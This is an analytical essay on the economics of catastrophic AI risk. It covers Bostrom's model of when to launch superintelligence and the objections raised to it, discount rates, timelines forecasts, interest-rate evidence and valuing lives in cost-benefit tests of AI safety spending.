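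| δ of 5% | never | 55.7 years | 12.5 years | 4.0 years |
| δ of 3%, life twice as good | launch at once | launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |

Time preference (δ) determines the best delay in building advanced AI only when safety research reduces risk slowly. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is about four years at any δ. If it removes 1% of the risk a year, the best delay ranges from zero to more than 50 years, depending on δ.

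When life after the launch is no better than today, a higher discount rate δ always lengthens the wait. But when life afterward is twice as good and the risk falls by 10% a year, raising δ from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people dislike postponing the better life.

If faster safety research cuts the risk by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best delay with no discounting drops from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to 3.4%. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion programme of AI safety research is therefore also good for living people by Bostrom's reasoning. His argument counts against long delays, and their programme requires no delay.

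Bostrom's figures probably make delay look too costly. A death rate of 2.5% a year would kill 200 million of today's 8 billion people in the first year, more than three times the 62 million who actually die. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a wait of ten or twenty years. With a more realistic death rate of 1% a year, the best delay for an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year rises from 9.4 years to about 17, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 8%. (This calculation keeps Bostrom's other assumptions and a δ of zero.)

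Age groups also have conflicting interests, which averages don't show. An 80-year-old who waits 17 years will probably miss the benefit, while a 20-year-old will probably live to receive it and face a much smaller risk. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people do. He argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should prefer an earlier date than the average suggests.

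Some people think that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and loses little by dying. Bostrom grants that this view would favour launching advanced AI much later, but he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

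### Fast to capability, then a pause

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before deploying it widely. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that safety researchers can learn more from the actual system than from weaker predecessors, because they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Safety progress is fast at first and then slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

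In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away, and until then research reduces the risk by 5% a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 16 months with the system reduce the remaining risk by about 48%, while the five years before it reduce the risk by only 23%.

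Suppose the risk starts at 20%, δ is 3% and life after the launch is twice as good. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan is to wait five years for the capability and then pause for about nine months, which leaves a risk of about 9% at launch. If developers could skip the five years, the best plan is to skip them and pause for 16 months, which leaves a risk of about 10%. People would reach the launch more than four years sooner, with roughly one percentage point more risk. With an initial risk of 95%, speeding up no longer helps.

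The numbers for safety progress are assumptions, and no one has measured how much researchers would learn from a finished superintelligence. The advice also depends on someone holding the finished system back. In the scenario above, developers who rush to build the system and launch it without a pause expose people to the full 20% risk, compared with 15% if they had launched after five years of slower development.

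Bostrom thinks the safest way for a leading company to pause is to use up its lead over its rivals, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends on its own when they catch up. But he estimates that the current leaders are a few months ahead, which might cover the first four months of rapid progress but not the productive year that follows.

He is more worried about pauses imposed by governments. Such pauses could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries. Hardware could also keep improving during a pause, causing a sudden jump in AI when it ended. A temporary ban could become permanent, so that people never receive the benefits. An international agreement might avoid some of these problems, but countries could cheat, and strict enforcement might require a dangerous concentration of power.

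Safety tests could make a pause more useful. Bostrom models developers who don't know how dangerous their system is but get a pass or fail result each time the risk drops by another fifth. In the scenario with five years to go, these tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios, good results let people launch sooner. The tests help only if those in charge are willing to change their plans when the system fails one.

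Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he warns readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

### When AI brings wealth as well as longer lives

Before building his model of safety spending, Charles Jones weighed AI's benefits against its dangers in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In that paper, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and people should tolerate a much larger total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

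Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it. Running the AI for another year gives people 10% more consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything they value. The gain is larger than the expected loss, so they should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the two are equal.

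If η is 1, people should stop after 40 years, when they would be about 55 times richer but would have faced a 33% total risk of extinction. If η is 2, further wealth loses value much faster, so they should stop after only four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

The table also includes a single gamble on AI that would make everyone limitlessly rich, with and without doubling their remaining years. Both cases use the same value of life and no time preference.

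| η | Total risk accepted by running AI for the best length of time | One-off risk accepted for limitless wealth | One-off risk accepted for limitless wealth and twice the remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% (40 years) | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 4% (4.5 years) | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 2% (2.4 years) | 8% | 54% |

As in Growiec and Prettner's model, wealth adds little when η is above 1. Extra years of life add a great deal, because this example values a second forty years as much as the first. The tolerated risk is therefore above 50% whether η is 2 or 3. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly material goods should be far more cautious than someone who expects it to delay death.

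This result depends on δ, just as Bostrom's does. With a δ of 3%, the 57% in the table falls to about 34%.

### The deal in which 97% of people die

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and answered many of the objections there. One reader started from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also represent the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. On that reading, a launch might be certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Before anyone knows who will survive, each person's life expectancy is 3% of 1,400 years, or 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch. This launch therefore passes the same life-expectancy test as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

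The reader expected nearly everyone to find this deal abhorrent, but added that it is still better than Bostrom's gamble for anyone who cares even slightly about the future. Under the deal, some 240 million people would survive and could have descendants, while the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving no survivors.

Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only that a launch raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, and that he did not intend it to show that such a risk is acceptable, although the paper's table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He also thought that killing people by lottery might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the consequences were identical. Some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would count against a deal in which a few people live for centuries.

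The reader answered that the problem remains in the more elaborate models, but at lower levels of risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%, even though waiting a few more decades would bring it close to zero.

Bostrom's moral distinction explains why the lottery is worse than the gamble, but it doesn't show that the gamble is a good one. A calculation of expected years doesn't capture the difference between the lottery and the gamble.

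His main remedy is to assume that extra years are worth less as lives get longer, at a rate taken from research in health economics. The adjustment is mild, lowering the threshold with no discounting from 97% to about 93%. The same rate implies that a person should accept almost a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. The research measured how people value the length of an ordinary life, so it is weak evidence about lives of 1,400 years.

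### Children, and a world that goes on

Other readers objected that people want more than years of good life for themselves. Jan Kulveit pointed out in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that most people also want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view can include these wishes, since the people who have them are alive now.

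Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He said the wish for the world to continue belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had left for later. He claims only that the person-affecting view deserves some weight among others, not that it is correct.

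Leaving out the last wish makes a large difference. One commenter recalculated Bostrom's simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Every launch date moved back by at least four years, and many moved by 10 to 20. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from almost 19% to about 6%. People in this example would still expect to live for another 1,008 years instead of 1,120. (The same commenter noticed an error in Bostrom's table. For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay should be about 31 years, not 14.)

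One commenter argued that falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions show that most people care mainly about the living, and cited the finding by Schubert and colleagues that few participants thought extinction uniquely bad unless prompted. A critic replied that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived out a happy life. Bostrom thought that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

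People can care far less about the distant future than about their parents and still give up a tenth of an enormous gain to keep humanity going.

### Häggström and the question of consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed that a thinker who did so much to draw attention to existential risk is now supplying arguments for building advanced AI quickly. He objects that the paper counts only people alive today and replaces their preferences with a measure of their well-being. He guesses, without survey evidence, that ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

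Häggström also finds the paper's disclaimers unsatisfactory. He argues that if critics attack the policy Bostrom's results favour, Bostrom can always reply that he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström also notes that the paper sometimes favours an immediate launch at a risk of 95%. This happens only if people don't discount at all and safety research makes little or no progress. With a δ of 3%, no improvement in the quality of life and no safety progress, the best choice at that risk is never to launch.

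Häggström's objection about consent is harder to answer. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation and bears the risk herself. With superintelligence, a few companies or governments would decide for everyone, including people who would refuse. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He doesn't demand unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban.

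Bostrom had answered a similar complaint on the forum. He said that a doctor can explain the risks and benefits while leaving the decision to the patient, and that a study of what serves people's interests need not settle who should decide. He expected the real decision to come, in any case, from a process that is neither fully legitimate nor morally ideal. This defends the study, but it is also a reason not to treat its results as permission. The best date for building advanced AI differs between an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old, and calculating an average doesn't give either of them the right to choose for the other.

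### If the longer lives don't come

The case for an early launch depends most on the 1,400 years. With a gain of only 20 years, the threshold is 33% with no discounting and about 15% with a δ of 3%. Bostrom considers the smaller gain in his first calculation, but his launch-timing tables all use the larger one.

Unequal access would have a similar effect. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why everyone should expect to receive the new medicine, when companies, rich people or a few countries might control it. Suppose a tenth of the population gets 1,400 years and everyone else keeps the usual 40. Then the highest risk worth taking for the average person is 77% with no discounting but only about 7% with a δ of 3%. People left out would have no reason to accept any risk, unless AI improved their lives in some other way.

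Bostrom's measure of risk also leaves out some bad outcomes. He notes that a hostile superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could rationally accept an even higher chance of losing control. A commenter objected that survival might be worse than death if AI let a few powerful people dominate everyone else forever. Years of such a life would count as a loss, so anyone who took the possibility seriously would accept less risk than the thresholds suggest.

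If ordinary medical research, or AI systems too limited to be dangerous, could slow ageing, people alive today would lose much less by waiting for superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the capability already exists, the initial risk is 50% and δ is 3%. The best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rate, but 6.3 years if mortality has already fallen to the level he expects after a successful launch. At a δ of 1.5%, the pause lengthens to almost 15 years.

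Some readers thought Bostrom should have estimated how likely advances in longevity medicine are instead of treating them as a variation on his main results. He agreed that such advances would be a good reason to build superintelligence later, but noted that progress has been slow. He suggested that AI might speed up this progress before becoming capable enough to be dangerous, which is a further reason to place any pause as late as possible.

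## When the choice of discount rate matters again

Switching from the highest official discount rate, 7%, to the lowest, 1.5%, multiplies the value of preventing a catastrophe by 1.7 if it is ten years away and by 14 if it is fifty years away. The present-generation case therefore avoids the dispute over Stern's rate only while the danger is close. Rapid economic growth or the risk of extinction could also revive the dispute, because both affect the discount rate that the Ramsey formula gives.

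### How distant the catastrophe can be

A benefit B that arrives after T years is worth a cost C paid today as long as B / (1 + r)^T is greater than C. The longest wait that still passes the test is

T = ln(B/C) / ln(1 + r)

With Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the benefit before discounting is 3.2 times the package's $400 billion cost. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a delay of about 17 years reduces the benefit's present value to the cost. With the inputs they consider more reasonable, the benefit before discounting is 27 times the cost, and the same reduction takes a delay of about 49 years.

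These limits count every American who would be saved, including people born between now and the catastrophe. Counting only people alive today shortens the limits. Shulman and Thornley's 80% share for living Americans applies only to a catastrophe in 2035, but a simple model can extend it to later dates. In a population of constant size in which everyone dies at 95, people alive today would receive (1 − T/95)² of the life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe T years from now. An age of 95 is not a realistic life expectancy, but it reproduces the 80% share at ten years. The share falls to 62% at 20 years and 35% at 39.

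| Discount rate | Cautious inputs, everyone alive at the time | Cautious inputs, only people alive today | More reasonable inputs, everyone alive at the time | More reasonable inputs, only people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 17 years | 13 years | 49 years | 35 years |
| 3% | 39 years | 22 years | 112 years | 54 years |
| 1.4% (Stern) | 83 years | 30 years | 237 years | 66 years |

A low discount rate lengthens the permitted wait much less if only people alive today count, because they die just as quickly whatever rate the government uses. On the cautious inputs, going from 7% to Stern's rate multiplies the wait in that case by little more than two, compared with almost five if everyone counts.

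The package's $10 billion AI programme on its own can be worth funding even if the danger is much further away. At a 7% discount rate, the programme would break even by cutting the risk by 0.004 percentage points if the danger were 24 years away, compared with 0.00155 points if it were ten years away. At 39 years, it would need to cut the risk by 0.011 points. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% risk for the century would still consider that a small reduction to expect from safety research.

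The effect of the discount rate depends on the delay between paying for protection and becoming safer, which may be shorter than the delay until the disaster. If a government could buy protection just before it needed it, it could postpone the cost as well, and discounting would reduce the cost and the benefit equally. Vaccine stockpiles partly fit this description. Research on controlling AI systems fits it less well, because money can't compress decades of work into a year. The discount rate then determines which measures to fund now and which to leave for later.

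### What the forecasts put a date on

The most prominent early forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that has revised them several times in 2026. One of its milestones is an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group judged that AI was advancing at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid progress. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

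On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that the AI company Anthropic's AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Four METR researchers reached this conclusion after spending 11 weeks at the company. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

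Such a quick revision should make readers cautious as well as alarmed. Even the most aggressive version of the group's earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's findings. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. METR's estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

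A broader panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May, before METR's report. The panel used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

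The difference between these forecasts matters far more than the disagreements among people who expect AI soon. At a 7% discount rate, a benefit in 2029 is worth 13% less than the same benefit in 2027, while a benefit in 2050 is worth 79% less. For a catastrophe in 2050, 24 years away, the package would fail at 7% on the cautious inputs. At 3%, on the same inputs, it would pass if everyone alive at the time counts and narrowly fail if only people alive today count. On the more reasonable inputs, it would pass at every rate in the table.

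Using only the median date slightly understates the package's value, because most of the present value comes from the early dates. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come after 8, 18, 31 or 49 years, which roughly matches the panel's spread. At 7%, the average present value is the same as for a catastrophe 20 years away. On the cautious inputs, that makes the benefit about $329 billion, still less than the package's cost.

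The panel's forecasts may also be too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. As a small example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. But underestimating 18 months of progress doesn't prove that a 24-year forecast is wrong, since later obstacles could be harder.

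All these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and a catastrophe could come years afterwards, or never. A dangerous system might also appear before AI meets the panel's definition, because AI could help someone make a weapon without outperforming lawyers and accountants. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would make their dates later. If a catastrophe came ten years after the capability, a capability reached in 2027 would mean a catastrophe in 2037, still inside the 13-year limit at 7%. The panel's 2050 would become 2060, which is outside the cautious limits at 7% and, for people alive today, at 3% too.

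Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls that timing an outlier, and reports that even most people in the field who fear such extreme risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months. Discounting would barely reduce the present value of a loss that close. A ten-year research programme would also do little to prevent it, since most of the money would arrive too late.

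### Growth and the value of a later life

In the Ramsey formula, faster growth raises the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner consider growth of 30% a year if AI goes well. With their baseline δ of 3% and η of 1.5, the formula gives a rate of 3% + (1.5 × 30%) = 48% a year. At that rate, £1,000 in ten years is worth about £20 today. A critic could use that rate to dismiss a catastrophe only ten years away.

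But the calculation applies a rate meant for money to lives, and it leaves out a second effect of growth. Richer people will pay more for safety, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises too. Let ε (epsilon) be the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%. If income grows at g a year, the VSL grows at εg. With continuous compounding, the value today of saving one life in t years is

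VSL today × e^(εgt) × e^(−(δ + ηg)t) = VSL today × e^(−(δ + (η − ε)g)t)

So the net discount rate on lives saved is

δ + (η − ε)g

If ε equals η, growth cancels out and only pure time preference remains. If ε is smaller than η, growth makes later lives count for less. The table assumes growth of 10% a year and a δ of 1%. Its last column gives the longest wait for which Shulman and Thornley's package passes with the cautious inputs, counting everyone alive at the time.

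| η | ε | Discount rate on money | Net rate on lives saved | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (VSL never rises) | 11% | 11% | 10.5 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 11% | 6% | 19 years |
| 1 | 1 (VSL proportional to income) | 11% | 1% | 116 years |
| 2 | 0 | 21% | 21% | 5.5 years |
| 2 | 1 | 21% | 11% | 10.5 years |
| 2 | 2 | 21% | 1% | 116 years |

With a VSL proportional to income, the package can wait 116 years if η is 1 but only about ten if η is 2. Climate economists were already arguing over whether η should be 1 or 2, but they had growth rates of around 2% in mind, at which the net rates on lives would be 1% and 3%.

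The two elasticities aren't independent, however. A person's VSL is the welfare she expects from the rest of her life divided by the welfare she gets from one more pound. When her consumption rises by 1%, the extra pound loses η% of its value to her, so by itself this raises her VSL by η%. Her life also becomes slightly better, which raises it a little more. If a year of life is worth v times what she consumes in it, the second effect adds 1/v, and

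ε = η + 1/v

Suppose v is 6. Then ε is about 1.17 when η is 1 and 2.17 when η is 2. In both cases the net rate on lives is δ − g/v. With 10% growth and a δ of 1%, that is about −0.7% a year at first. Saving a life after several years of rapid growth would be worth slightly more than saving one today, because the person saved would have a better life. So for someone whose choices fit the Ramsey formula, the high rates of 11% and 21% apply only to money.

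Net discount rates on lives come out high when an analyst takes η from one kind of evidence and ε from another. Quiggin notes that the return on shares suggests an η above 1, while the way workers respond to dangerous jobs suggests about 0.5. Since the American VSL comes mainly from those workers' wages, a low ε from that evidence should be used with the low η. Combining it with an η of 2 from the stock market makes safety in a rich future look less valuable than it would be to the people living then.

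Government practice lies between the extremes. Shulman and Thornley cite an Environmental Protection Agency estimate of the value of a statistical life (VSL) for 2021, about $12.2 million, that allows for growth in real incomes. An agency that raised its discount rate on money to 21% because of AI, but left the VSL unchanged, would reject nearly every measure that saves lives a decade from now, including ordinary road safety measures.

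The order of events also matters, because the formula uses growth between today and the date when the benefit arrives. If a dangerous AI comes before the boom, growth up to the catastrophe is ordinary and the 10% doesn't enter the calculation. It enters only if the economy grows rapidly for years while the danger persists.

### When the discount rate already includes extinction

Stern set δ at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance of extinction, which comes to about 9.5% over a century. Ord's estimate for AI alone is 10% over a century, or about 0.105% a year, which is more than Stern allowed for all causes together.

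Some people think the danger from AI is much higher. If it were 1% a year and the rest of Stern's approach stayed the same, δ would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The chance of extinction within a century would be 63%, and welfare a century from now would keep 37% of its weight instead of 90%. Stern's overall rate would rise from 1.4% to 2.3%, reducing the present value of a £1,000 climate loss in a hundred years from £249 to £103.

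Someone who accepts all of Stern's ethical premises but fears AI should spend less on preventing climate harm a century away. Preventing that harm may still be worthwhile, though. In Weitzman's example of a 5% loss of income in a hundred years, the benefit falls from 4.5 times the cost to 1.8 times.

A constant 1% annual hazard is also a strong assumption. People who worry about AI often expect a dangerous period, after which humanity has either lost control or learned to manage the technology. If the hazard were 1% a year for 20 years and then returned to 0.1%, welfare a century from now would keep about 75% of its weight. The 18% chance of extinction in those 20 years would be alarming, but it would affect climate policy much less than a constant 1% hazard would.

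Quiggin suggests a broader reason for discounting, which covers any disaster great enough that "all bets are off" in calculations about the future, even if some people survive. The risk of a war that destroyed the world's governments would then belong in δ too. An AI boom could have a similar effect without harming anyone, if it made clean energy so cheap that today's climate spending became unnecessary. A high δ might then express doubt about whether a project will still be relevant, a more ordinary concern than extinction.

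All of this treats the hazard as fixed, as it is for people planning a flood barrier. A 1% yearly hazard leaves humanity with a 61% chance of surviving fifty years, so planners should multiply the barrier's benefits in the fiftieth year by 0.61. A safety programme that removed the hazard completely would instead get its value from the hazard, because it would raise humanity's chance of being alive in the fiftieth year from 61% to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points.

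An analyst who applied the same hazard-adjusted rate to both projects would wrongly multiply the safety programme's 39 points by 0.61 and credit it with only 24, penalising it for the danger it removes. She should instead leave the AI hazard out of δ and compare the chances of survival with and without the programme. A programme that only halves the hazard raises the chance of surviving fifty years from 61% to 78%, a gain of 17 points. Dangers that the programme can't affect, such as an asteroid, should stay in the rate.

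Lowering the AI hazard also makes other long-term projects more valuable. If safety research halved a constant hazard of 1% a year, the weight on welfare a century from now would rise from 37% to 61%, and preventing climate harm at that date would be worth about 65% more. An appraisal based only on deaths from AI leaves out this gain, though most of it would go to people not yet born.

### What interest rates can reveal

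Financial markets might offer a way to check the forecasts. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that investors who expected advanced AI soon would push up long-term real interest rates, whether they thought it would go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer later want to spend more now, so they borrow more or save less. People who expect to die soon see little point in saving. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so interest rates have to rise to attract them. In the Ramsey formula, a boom raises g and a risk of extinction raises δ.

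When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first wrote about AI and interest rates, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood. Their 2023 paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develops the argument into a method for forecasting AI from asset prices.

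If investors were sure that growth would be 2% a year for ten years and 10% a year for the next twenty, average growth over the thirty years would be 7.3%. The Ramsey formula would then put the thirty-year rate about 5 percentage points higher than with steady 2% growth if η is 1, and nearly 11 points higher if η is 2, increases too large to overlook.

The effect is much smaller if investors give the boom only a 20% chance, which raises the thirty-year rate by 0.6 to 0.7 points. A 20% chance of extinction over the same thirty years raises it by about 0.7 points. The figures are so close because an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to people who are either dead or nine times richer. Even if investors gave each outcome a 20% chance, the rate would rise by about 1.5 points, which government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy could also cause.

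Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI, but weak evidence about a moderate risk. A small risk is enough for the present-generation case, and a 1% chance of extinction within thirty years would add only about 0.03 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, too little to detect in bond prices.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) challenges an earlier step in the argument by distinguishing two kinds of economic growth. Growth can give people more of what they already buy, so that an extra dollar soon becomes worth less to them, or it can create things that no amount of money buys today. If AI brought treatments that slowed ageing, a dollar saved for them might be worth more than a dollar now. People would then save more, and interest rates could fall even though investors expected dramatic progress.

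People may also accumulate wealth because they expect it to have strategic value once transformative AI arrives. Maresca (2025) models households that do this, and finds that expectations alone could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. But in the model the interest rate also differs from the return that capital earns in production, because households accept a lower productive return in exchange for the strategic value of owning wealth. Someone who inferred growth expectations directly from interest rates would then partly be measuring competition for wealth.

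The equity premium puzzle complicates this question, as it did the climate dispute. A theory that fails to explain a gap of several percentage points between the returns on shares and bonds is unreliable for detecting beliefs about AI that might move interest rates by one percentage point.

Official work in 2026 shows no sign that real interest rates have risen as much as they would if investors confidently expected a boom. Freeman and Groom took government bond yields into account and still put the real risk-free rate at 2%, whereas investors certain of the boom described above would demand around 7% or more on thirty-year loans. Chow and colleagues suggested that such AI may be far off or that markets may be mistaken. A third possibility is that investors think a boom or a catastrophe is quite possible but not likely.

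If expectations of AI did raise interest rates, they would also raise the discount rates of governments that follow the market, as Nordhaus recommended. Suppose investors came to fear extinction and hope for a boom in equal measure, and the official rate rose from 3% to 4.5% as a result. On the cautious inputs, the longest wait at which Shulman and Thornley's package passes would fall from 39 years to 26. The government would become less willing to pay for protection because investors had become more worried, unless it removed the AI hazard from the rate before appraising measures to reduce it.

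## How a life is valued when everyone is at risk

When a catastrophe is only about ten years away, the dollar value a government puts on each life can matter more than its discount rate. Shulman and Thornley cautiously value an American life at $7 million, and their package of preventive measures would fail a cost-benefit test at any value below about $4.3 million. American agencies estimate such values mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, which might add a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. A critic could accept these values for seat belt rules and still doubt that they apply to an event that kills most people on Earth.

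### Where the official figures come from

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more. Workers who take it accept $1,000 for that risk, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Economists estimate this wage premium by comparing wages across many occupations and adjusting for other differences between jobs and workers. They also look at what people pay for smoke alarms, airbags and bicycle helmets. Wage comparisons give misleading estimates if workers don't know the risks or have no safer job available. Surveys that ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk avoid these problems, but respondents don't have to spend any money.

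Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary widely. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, put the usual range at 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7. They cite a study of airbags and used-car prices that found a VSL of $9 million to $11 million, and a study of soldiers' re-enlistment decisions that found only $3 million to $4 million. At the soldiers' figure, Shulman and Thornley's package would fail a cost-benefit test on the cautious inputs, though people who choose military careers may mind danger less than most.

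American agencies use values near the middle of the usual range. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and real incomes rose (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, web page updated March 2026). The health department's central figure is $14.1 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). Using the transport figure doubles the package's benefit at a 7% discount rate, from $646 billion to about $1.3 trillion, more than three times its cost.

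### From 1 in 10,000 to a whole population

The EPA cautions that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Someone facing certain death can pay no more than she owns or can borrow. Martin and Pindyck cite work by Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, who used data on the health spending of about 8,000 Americans to estimate a VSL of $8.4 million but found that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death.

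A country faces the same limit. Martin and Pindyck calculate that the whole American population is worth about $3,000 trillion at official VSLs, while the economy's output over the next 40 years is worth roughly $800 trillion. Because the country could not pay the larger sum, they conclude that adding up individual VSLs overstates what a society would pay when very many lives are at stake.

This limit applies to the total payment, however, not to the payment per unit of risk. The package costs each American about $1,210 and lowers their risk of death over the decade by 0.055 percentage points, or 5.5 in 10,000, which is only a few times the risk in the wage studies. For this purpose, the size of the change in each person's risk matters more than the number of people who would die together.

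Martin and Pindyck's model can show where the VSL stops being a good guide. They treat each death as equivalent to a large fall in consumption, which they choose so that the model matches the observed VSL. With an η of 2 and a VSL of 7 times lifetime consumption, a death is as bad as losing 88% of consumption. The largest share of her lifetime consumption that a person would give up to remove a risk p of dying is then

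1 − 1 / (1 + 7p)

The usual method multiplies the VSL by the risk, which gives 7p. On the same assumptions, she would need at least 7p / (1 − 8p) in extra consumption to accept the risk, if the money is useful to her only when she survives. (This formula adapts their model and is not in their paper.) The table gives all three amounts as shares of lifetime consumption.

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
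|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055% (the package, cautious inputs) | 0.39% | 0.38% | 0.39% |
| 0.28% (the package, more reasonable inputs) | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% | 58% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% | 350% |
| 100% | 700% | 88% | no sum is enough |

At a risk of 1%, which Jones uses as a benchmark for AI, the usual method is off by less than a tenth. At 10% it greatly overstates what a person would pay to avoid the risk, because her wealth limits what she can pay, and greatly understates what she would demand to accept it, because her demand has no such limit. If η is 2, no sum would compensate her for a risk of 12.5% or more, because there is a ceiling on how much better off wealth can make her. If η is 1, some sum always would, although at a 10% risk it already exceeds her lifetime consumption.

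Which column applies depends partly on people's rights. If taxpayers are buying protection against a natural hazard, the natural measure is the most they would pay for it. If a company creates the danger and people have a right not to face it, the company arguably owes them what they would demand to accept it. Shulman and Thornley use willingness to pay, which gives the lower estimate of the benefit. The choice makes little difference for someone who puts the risk near 1%, but someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone would demand more than eight times as much to accept the risk as she would pay to remove it.

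A catastrophe also differs from an industrial accident because the loss is shared. A worker who dies usually leaves relatives who can inherit her savings or claim on her life insurance, and Martin and Pindyck allow for this by giving the wealth of the dead some value. After an extinction, there would be no heirs or insurers. A parent would also lose more than estimates based on wages for dangerous work suggest, because parents who take dangerous jobs expect their children to live.

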